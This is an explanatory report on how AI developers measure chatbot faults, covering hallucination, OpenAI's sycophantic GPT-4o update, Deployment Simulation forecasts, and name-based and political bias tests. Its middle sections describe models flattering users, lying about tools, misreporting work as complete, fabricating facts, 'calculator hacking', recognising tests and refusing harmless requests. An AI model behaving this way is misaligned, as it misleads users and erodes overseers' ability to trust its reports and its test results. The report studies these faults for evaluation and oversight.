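The evidence on whether longer reasoning reduces errors is mixed. In the August 2025 measurement, gpt-5-thinking made major errors less than half as often as the faster gpt-5-main. But o3, which also reasoned before answering, did slightly worse than GPT-4o, which didn't. Candid.Technology reported earlier that o3 had hallucinated 33% of the time in OpenAI's own testing, twice as often as the older reasoning model o1. o3 made more claims, so it got more right and more wrong. Reasoning lets a model check its steps, as when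 it counts letters in DEEPSEEK, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. It also makes users wait longer and uses more computing power for each answer.

Abstention offers the best tradeoff, at least on short factual questions. Compared with o4-mini, which answered nearly every question, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones. Most of o4-mini's extra answers were therefore wrong. These are different models, so abstention may not explain the whole difference.

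Getting a model to abstain at the right moments is much harder. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, and o3 recognised 44%. gpt-5-thinking did better when the missing information was obvious. When asked about an image that OpenAI had removed, it gave a deceptive response 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. None of these figures measure how often a model abstains when it could have answered correctly, and users may well object to a chatbot that does so often. Long answers are a further problem because the model should leave out a doubtful claim but keep the rest.

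Training on errors that users have flagged should make those errors less common. The falling rate of repeated errors is consistent with that, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI doesn't say in its descriptions of the test whether it also trained on similar conversations. If it did, the second measurement would partly reflect that training. Correcting individual facts can also lead to more errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new information reduced hallucinations at first and then increased them. Like Google's removal of two liver-test queries, this remedy addresses only faults that somebody has reported.

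Asking the same question several times can also show when a model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A company could withhold answers that vary between runs, as Pandey and colleagues did with Apple's model, but five runs would take roughly five times as much computing.

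## How OpenAI tests ChatGPT updates before and after release

When OpenAI reruns conversations that users have flagged, it can only check for errors that somebody noticed and disliked. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, flatter people and agree with them too readily. Test users seemed to like this fault, and OpenAI rolled the update back within days. The company has since developed a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, by having it answer real users' messages before release.

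### The April 2025 update

This fault is usually called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. It can overlap with hallucination, as when a model confirms a user's false belief, but a flattering answer can do harm without stating anything false. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations about hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

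The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its models after pretraining. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

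Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about tone and style, and nobody listed sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

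None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, while tests of hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress.

The A/B test was a particularly weak safeguard because OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in training. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for people. The experts' impressions didn't have this problem, so they deserved more weight, even though they were vague.

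OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. This was much quicker than Anthropic's month-long repair in 2025, but the update still reached a great many people in those few days, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

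In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Software developer Willison (2025) called the statement "relatively thin" in a blog post, but compared the longer, later review to a good postmortem of a service outage. In the review, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised sycophancy tests, an optional early trial for some updates, and notes on known limitations with each update.

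Test results conflicted again in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model with new versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. Experiments with live users showed no increase in undesirable responses, so OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the disagreement. The live evidence was better than in 2025 because it counted bad responses rather than measuring whether users were pleased. But bad responses about self-harm are rare in ordinary traffic, so an experiment has to be very large to rule out an increase.

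### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's older release tests include a set called Challenging Prompts, made from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Like the test on flagged conversations, it can't show how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating that, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

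1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes the old reply and everything after it.
3. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
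5. An automated grader with fixed instructions counts how often each listed fault occurs, and this rate becomes the forecast.
6. After release, the same grader examines production traffic, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to explain a clause in a lease and then asked whether a landlord could enforce it. The simulation would keep both questions and GPT-5.2's explanation, but GPT-5.4 would answer the second question. It would end there, without showing how the user would have responded. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. That may be true of the faults they counted, but OpenAI had said that when making the 2025 update, it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

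The method also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For several traditional test sets, the figure was at least 98.9%.

Newer models may be better at recognising tests. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model inventing the results of commands that could not safely run. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. A mixture of models had produced that traffic, so some of the gap may reflect differences between Astra and those models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. The reduction was about 57% on tasks where neither model's reasoning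 showed awareness of being tested, so this awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result.

### Whose conversations OpenAI used

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were reasoning models.

The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, requests through other companies' software, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons it also left out every conversation with an attached file. The forecasts are therefore of little use for conversations in which someone uploads a contract or a lab report, and people may use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions. The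 study also did not cover the fast models, although OpenAI described the lowest reasoning settings in its August 2026 card as representing the vast majority of ChatGPT usage.

The graders looked for 20 faults. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate and self-harm, and most of the others concerned dishonesty. Some of the dishonesty categories resemble hallucination but have narrower definitions. For example, "fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are not. Other factual errors don't count, so these rates are not comparable with the factual error rates in OpenAI's system cards.

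Two categories cover reinforcing delusions and encouraging harmful dependence, but none covers ordinary flattery. If OpenAI had run this version of the method in April 2025, it would probably have needed the audit in step 4 to notice that GPT-4o had become too agreeable.

### How good the forecasts were

A basic test of the method is whether it can predict if a fault will become more or less common. The researchers could compare it with Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, for a total of 27 cases.

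| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation predicted large changes much better than the older tests did. The older tests missed six large changes, but three of those concerned extremism, where none of the models had given an unsafe response to the test prompts, so the tests predicted no change. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the older tests seven times. For small changes, both methods did little better than chance.

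OpenAI can also identify the large changes only after release. Before release, it must decide whether to believe a forecast that a fault will double. The 92% success rate on large changes doesn't measure how often such forecasts are right, because it leaves out cases where the forecast was large and the real change was small.

The researchers also compared forecast and real rates for all 20 faults in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 5 to 10 the same as a rise from 100 to 200. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15.

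The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are common in every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

Williams and colleagues ran a formal version of this comparison and found no overall gain. The simulation was closer than GPT-5.2's rates for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. The table shows five of the faults related to honesty, in cases per 100,000 replies.

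| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misreporting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools very accurately, and OpenAI could have used it to foresee a threefold increase that was not apparent from the old rate. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, when they actually rose.

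The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. OpenAI would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own post-release conversations. Changes in what users asked could not explain any gap between these answers and the real ones, so the gap had to come from the simulation or from chance. They concluded that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was a difference in how they ran the model, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, but they found the explanation after the fact, and only forecasts for later models can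 confirm it.

The comparison with Challenging Prompts is also in some doubt. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and revised ones on 20 April, after release but before anyone had looked at the outcomes. With the March forecasts, the simulation's advantage in estimating rates could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.13). The evidence was much stronger with the April forecasts (*p* = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake that had made the older tests look worse than they were. Correcting it weakened the result to *p* = 0.047, and the researchers say the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

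The same grader produces both figures, so even a perfect match would only show that the simulation predicts what the grader will flag. As in the audits of Google's overviews, the grader's false alarms distort the figures most when faults are rare.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used the method for its GPT-5.6 card in July 2026, though only for Sol. It had Sol and the older GPT-5.5 respond to messages from GPT-5.5 conversations, then compared the two simulations. If the simulation distorts both models' behaviour in the same way, the distortion mostly cancels out in the comparison.

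OpenAI forecast that Sol would conceal uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misreport work as complete about 30% less often. It found no calculator hacking. The 10% reduction would make little difference to an individual user. At GPT-5.4's rate, a person who received 20 replies a day would encounter concealed uncertainty about once every 20 days. With the reduction, it would be about once every 22 days.

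The statistical evidence for these changes is also fairly weak. OpenAI counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many faults at once. If the true rates of 20 faults had not changed, about two would still pass that test. The simulated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 differed from its real rates by a median factor of 1.5, so the evidence for a 10% improvement depends heavily on the simulation being off by the same factor for both models.

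Some faults increased in the simulation, but OpenAI did not consider these increases particularly risky, partly because fabricated facts were very rare. It also forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged that the model still met its safety standard.

The last step of the method is to check the forecasts after release. OpenAI could not do this fairly for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making the forecasts. It said it would prioritize these checks in future cards. Until it publishes such checks, the GPT-5.4 study remains the best evidence of how far to trust the forecasts.

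### How many conversations it takes to find a rare fault

If a fault occurs in a share *p* of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At a rate of 0.003%, the chance of seeing at least one case in 100,000 replies is 1 − 0.99997<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 95%, and the expected number of cases is three. At a rate of 0.001%, the chance falls to about 63% and the expected number is one.

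A fault this rare can still affect many people. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had received one reply a week, a fault rate of 0.003% would have meant 15,000 faulty replies a week.

Finding one case in a sample is of little use unless somebody recognises it as a new kind of fault. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times. In their sample of about 700,000 conversations, a fault with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average, so it would very likely reach that threshold. The audit found no new kind of fault. The only evidence that it can find one is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which the researchers say it would have caught before release. That fault was relatively common, so the case doesn't show that the audit would detect a subtle fault that appeared only ten times.

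OpenAI says the method can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. So OpenAI still needs tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour.

### Can outsiders repeat the method?

Independent researchers don't have access to OpenAI's production traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic.

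Public conversations from WildChat gave useful but rough estimates of fault rates. In Williams and colleagues' comparisons of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests with WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the conversations were written before that fault existed.

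WildChat is least reliable for the faults closest to hallucination. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for six faults that they associate with agents and tools, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and misreported work. WildChat's conversations are old and mostly short, and about 3% of the sampled ones contain only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader made the average estimate only somewhat worse, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without knowing what the model was unsure about.

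Outsiders can still use public conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misbehaviour. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool, the two rankings almost matched. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations provide evidence about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also warn that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Using another OpenAI model as the grader hardly changed the ranking, but both graders could share the same preference.

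An outside group could repeat this comparison with a grader from a different company, but it could not check its estimates of how often ChatGPT misbehaves, because only OpenAI has the real rates. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers test newer public datasets against their private traffic and publish how closely the two agree.

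## Social and political bias in chatbot answers

Bias is usually invisible in a single chatbot answer, whereas a grader can often spot a fabricated fact by reading one conversation. Suggesting nursing to a user called Ashley may be good advice, and is a sign of bias only if a user called Brian would have received a different suggestion for the same request. Bias is also harder to measure in chatbot answers than in lending decisions, because answers are free text and can't be counted like approvals and refusals, and the developer usually has no record of users' race or sex. Developers therefore change one detail of a request, such as the user's name or political slant, and compare the answers.

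### The same request under different names

ChatGPT often has a user's name because the user mentioned it in a conversation. In 2024 OpenAI's researchers tested whether its answers to the same request changed when the name suggested a different sex or ethnic group. They used a second model, based on GPT-4o, to compare the answers without the names and judge whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes. In one published example, an older version of ChatGPT was asked for a YouTube title and gave "John" one about life hacks and "Amanda" one about dinner recipes.

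Answers to the same request vary by chance, so the comparison has to allow for that. Suppose the answers fit a stereotype in 3% of pairs (Amanda gets the recipes) and reverse it in 2% (John gets them). Chance alone should produce both kinds of pair equally often, so only the difference of one percentage point is evidence that the names affected the answers.

OpenAI used an automated grader to compare hundreds of thousands of pairs, so people had to read fewer private conversations. To check the grader, the company gave it and human raters the same public chats. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports that the grader and the raters agreed more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race and ethnicity. The grader also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. ChatGPT may have stereotyped less by race, or the grader may have missed more of the racial stereotypes.

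Overall, OpenAI found harmful stereotypes in roughly 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of request with older models. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story had the highest rates. The study measured only the effect of users' names, so it could not detect differences caused by dialect or the subjects users raise, which may also reveal their background.

The study also tested only the user's own name. Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024) describes a test that varied the names of other people. GPT-4 suggested paying far less for a used bicycle when the seller was called Jamal Washington than when the seller had a white-sounding name. The seller, who would lose money, is not using the chatbot and would never see its answer. This kind of test is easier to score because the answer is a number, so nobody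 has to judge whether two texts differ in a harmful way.

### The name test in system cards

OpenAI now runs a smaller version of its study on new models. This version uses more than 600 prompts and compares only male and female names, so it does not measure racial bias. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. It considers them about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's result by ten to estimate the rate of bias in normal use.

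That division is a weak point because the factor of ten may suit GPT-4o-mini, but a newer model could have trouble with different requests. The test may make newer models look less biased than they are, and so may OpenAI's test on user-flagged conversations. GPT-4o is still the grader, which helps keep results comparable between cards, but it may miss forms of stereotyping that the original study didn't check it on.

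The test is also too small to detect modest changes. If a model showed a harmful difference on 1% of 600 prompts, OpenAI would report this as 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02% to 0.18%. OpenAI reports in its April 2026 system card that GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is decent evidence that harmful differences did not become much more common between those versions, but the rate could have risen by half without the test detecting it.

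OpenAI used the same test for GPT-5.6 in July and published the scores in a chart. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published in September, has no main section on bias, although the two earlier cards had one. The company may still be running the test.

### How Google's correction for bias went wrong

A company that finds a bias has to correct it without causing a new fault. Google failed to do this in February 2024 with the image generator in its Gemini chatbot. Image models learn from existing pictures, so a request for "a doctor" can easily produce only white men. Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people, but Gemini also did this in historical scenes. Users shared generated pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms and of American founding fathers who weren't white.

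On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave two explanations in a blog post. The tuning had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

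Six months later, in late August 2024, Google began to bring back images of people, using a new model called Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got access first, and Google still blocked photorealistic images of identifiable people and any images of children.

The original correction was reasonable for requests like "a doctor", which leaves race and sex open, but not for "a German soldier in 1943", which mostly doesn't. If Google had tested only requests of the first kind, the correction would have looked like a complete success. Google also needed to test many requests where variety would be a mistake, and to score accuracy separately. Rolling back to an untuned version would presumably have restored the original bias.

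### OpenAI's test of political bias

People also disagree about what a fair answer to a political question would look like. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has one neutral question, two that lean mildly left or right, and two in emotionally charged language. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question describes border policy as racist, and the charged conservative one describes the country as being invaded.

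GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, for five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one.
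- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

OpenAI found little or no bias in answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. The most common faults were expressing personal opinions, favoring one side in coverage, and amplifying the user's political slant. Amplifying the user's slant resembles the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

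Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models lean left. The liberal questions may have been more provocative, since the five versions of a question differ in content as well as slant. For instance, one mildly liberal question is about why conservatives oppose immigration, while its conservative counterpart is about the costs of an open border.

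The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than the older GPT-4o and o3. These are average scores, so the fall could mean fewer biased answers, milder ones or both. The percentage may understate the improvement, because even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. If an old model scored 0.10, a new one 0.07 and the reference answers 0.05, the new model would have closed 60% of the gap between the old model and the reference answers. However, GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers against OpenAI's standards, so a good score mainly shows that a model follows those standards.

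Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, disputes OpenAI's description of its goal as objectivity. The objection has some force, because most of the five categories concern how the model talks to the user and none covers factual accuracy. A calm answer that mentioned both sides could score well even if it got a statistic wrong in one party's favour.

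### What "less than 0.01%" means

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of production traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That is fewer than 100,000 in every billion. But most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes and emails, which give it little opportunity to be politically biased. A more useful figure would be the share of political answers that are biased:

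share of political answers biased = share of all answers biased / share of all answers that are political.

OpenAI attributes the low overall rate of bias partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions, but it did not publish how rare they are. An overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political answers were biased if 1% of all responses were political, and 10% if only 0.1% were.

The figure also depends on what counts as a sign of bias. The reference answers score above zero, so OpenAI must have used some higher cut-off, which it did not state. It also did not publish the grader's rates of false alarms or missed cases on production traffic. If the grader wrongly flagged one unbiased answer in 20,000, those false alarms would account for half of a 0.01% rate.

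The test covers US English in detail, though OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. It leaves out behaviour tied to web search, because separate systems choose the sources. That is a serious gap for a product people use to ask about current politics, because the choice of sources can slant an answer.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a test that compares a model's answers to two requests on the same contentious topic from opposing perspectives, such as requests about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

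Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, which is high when both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two measure how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
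|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four as similar, which seems right. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret because Anthropic tested Claude with its latest system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so the table doesn't show how ChatGPT would have compared with Claude as people use them. Llama's low score is more convincing because Anthropic tested Llama with its system prompt.

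Anthropic also checked whether its choice of grader mattered. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Some of the models' agreement could be chance, because most pairs were even-handed. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would still agree 82% of the time. The human disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, since a Democrat and a Republican can honestly differ about whether two essays are equally persuasive. Two models trained on similar text may agree because they miss the same biases.

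The graders' results differed most for Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a subsample of 250 prompts, reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Sonnet's stricter grading is better here, because a chatbot that writes an essay for one side and only politely acknowledges the other has not treated them equally.

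### Where the definitions differ

OpenAI's grader compares each answer with an ideal, while Anthropic's compares it with the answer given to the other side. The two approaches would often give the same result, but they can differ when a model treats both sides equally badly.

| What the model does | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an equally strong one-sided essay for each side, on request | Acceptable | High |
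| Amplifies the anger of both liberal and conservative users | Biased | Could be high |
| Gives the same personal opinion to users on both sides | Biased | Probably low, since it helps one side more |
| Says more for the side with better evidence | Depends on whether both views count as legitimate | Could be low |

The last row is the hardest. An accurate answer about who won the 2020 presidential election will disappoint many supporters of one party, but a chatbot that made an equally strong case for both answers would mislead people. Economists disagree about some effects of a higher minimum wage, so a balanced answer on that topic is also the accurate one. Many political questions fall between these two cases. OpenAI limits its rule to topics with "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", and Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate as well as even-handed, but someone still has to decide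 which views deserve equal treatment.

Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that other measures might show quite different results. Its test is also limited because it mainly covers American politics, uses a single reply to a short prompt, and gives every topic equal weight, however much voters care about it.

### What readers think

A third approach is to ask the public. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil-society groups across the political spectrum, but such sessions can't show how common a perception is.

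Harrison (2025) describes a larger study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. If only Republicans had perceived it, their own views might have explained the result. The researchers also prompted many of the models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

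The participants saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's, which fits how GPT-5 and Gemini later ranked in Anthropic's test. But they saw the second-most slant in models from xAI, whose Grok 4 scored 96% in that test. xAI may have changed its models in the meantime. A model could also help both sides equally when asked to argue a case and still sound left-leaning when answering an open question.

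A true statement can sound partisan, so perceived slant isn't the same as error. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that the public probably perceives more bias than OpenAI's research finds. The public and the research could both be right, because a reader might notice a slight preference in wording that a grader scores close to zero.

### US rules on "unbiased" AI

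These definitions began to matter for government contracts on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies. One of its examples was an image model, evidently Gemini, that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers. Under the order's two principles, language models that agencies buy should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

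Axios reported in October 2025 that it was still unclear how companies could comply. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests during this period, and Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's as a response to the political climate as the administration stepped up its campaign. Both companies had a commercial reason to show good results, so it helps that Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions for others to use.

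In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a system card, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance did not set a maximum bias score or prescribe a particular test.

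This approach relies on disclosure, so it mostly avoids the problem of measuring neutrality. It could reveal a deliberate instruction, such as a system prompt to favour one party. It is much less likely to reveal a slant the model picked up from its training data, because no document would record it. The companies' tests are better suited to detecting that kind of slant, but a vendor could choose whichever definition of neutrality favoured its model.

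Critics, including the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the order would pressure companies to adopt the government's political views and abandon work on reducing bias. Supporters could answer that a government may decide what it buys, and that the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to everyone else. In practice, the order could still affect those other products, because developers often sell the same underlying model to agencies and the public.

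The worry about bias reduction is also reasonable. The order treats manipulating how race or sex is represented in a model's output as an ideological fault. Read literally, this could cover pictures of doctors of varied race and sex as well as the invented soldiers. OpenAI's name test should be easier to defend, since its aim is to give users named Brian and Ashley equally good answers.

Nobody has a measure of neutrality that all sides accept, but testers can measure specific behaviour, such as whether a model refuses one side more often. An agency could ask each vendor to run both companies' tests with the settings its employees would use. It could also have Democrats and Republicans separately rate a sample of the answers. If a model did well on one test and badly on another, the agency would at least know, before buying it, which kind of bias it showed.

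## Meta's housing ads: correcting bias while the system runs

Bias in ad delivery is harder for the people affected to notice than bias in a chatbot's answer, because someone who never sees an ad for a flat usually doesn't know that other people did. But it is easier to measure, because the company delivering the ad can count who saw it. From January 2023, a court settlement required Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to count the viewers of its American housing ads by sex and estimated race, and to correct imbalances while the ads were still running.

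### How an ad misses part of its audience

An advertiser chooses who may see an ad, for example every adult in a city, and sets a budget. Meta decides which of those people actually see it. Whenever it has space to show one of them an ad, it holds an automatic auction between the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

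total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta generally also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose the bid is $2, the quality score is worth 1 cent, and the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. The ad is then worth 7 cents when shown to a man and 5 cents when shown to a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 6 cents, every man in the audience sees the ad and no woman does, although the advertiser asked for both. Competing ads vary in practice, so real skews are less extreme, but a small gap in predicted click rates can still cause a large difference in who sees the ad.

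The budget can have a similar effect. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, a small budget buys more views among men, and a system designed to get the most clicks for the money will spend it there.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) demonstrated skewed ad delivery on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*. They separated Facebook's choices from the advertiser's targeting by comparing paired ads. An ad's content and its budget each contributed significantly to the skew, even when the targeting was highly inclusive. Later audits found skewed delivery of job and education ads too.

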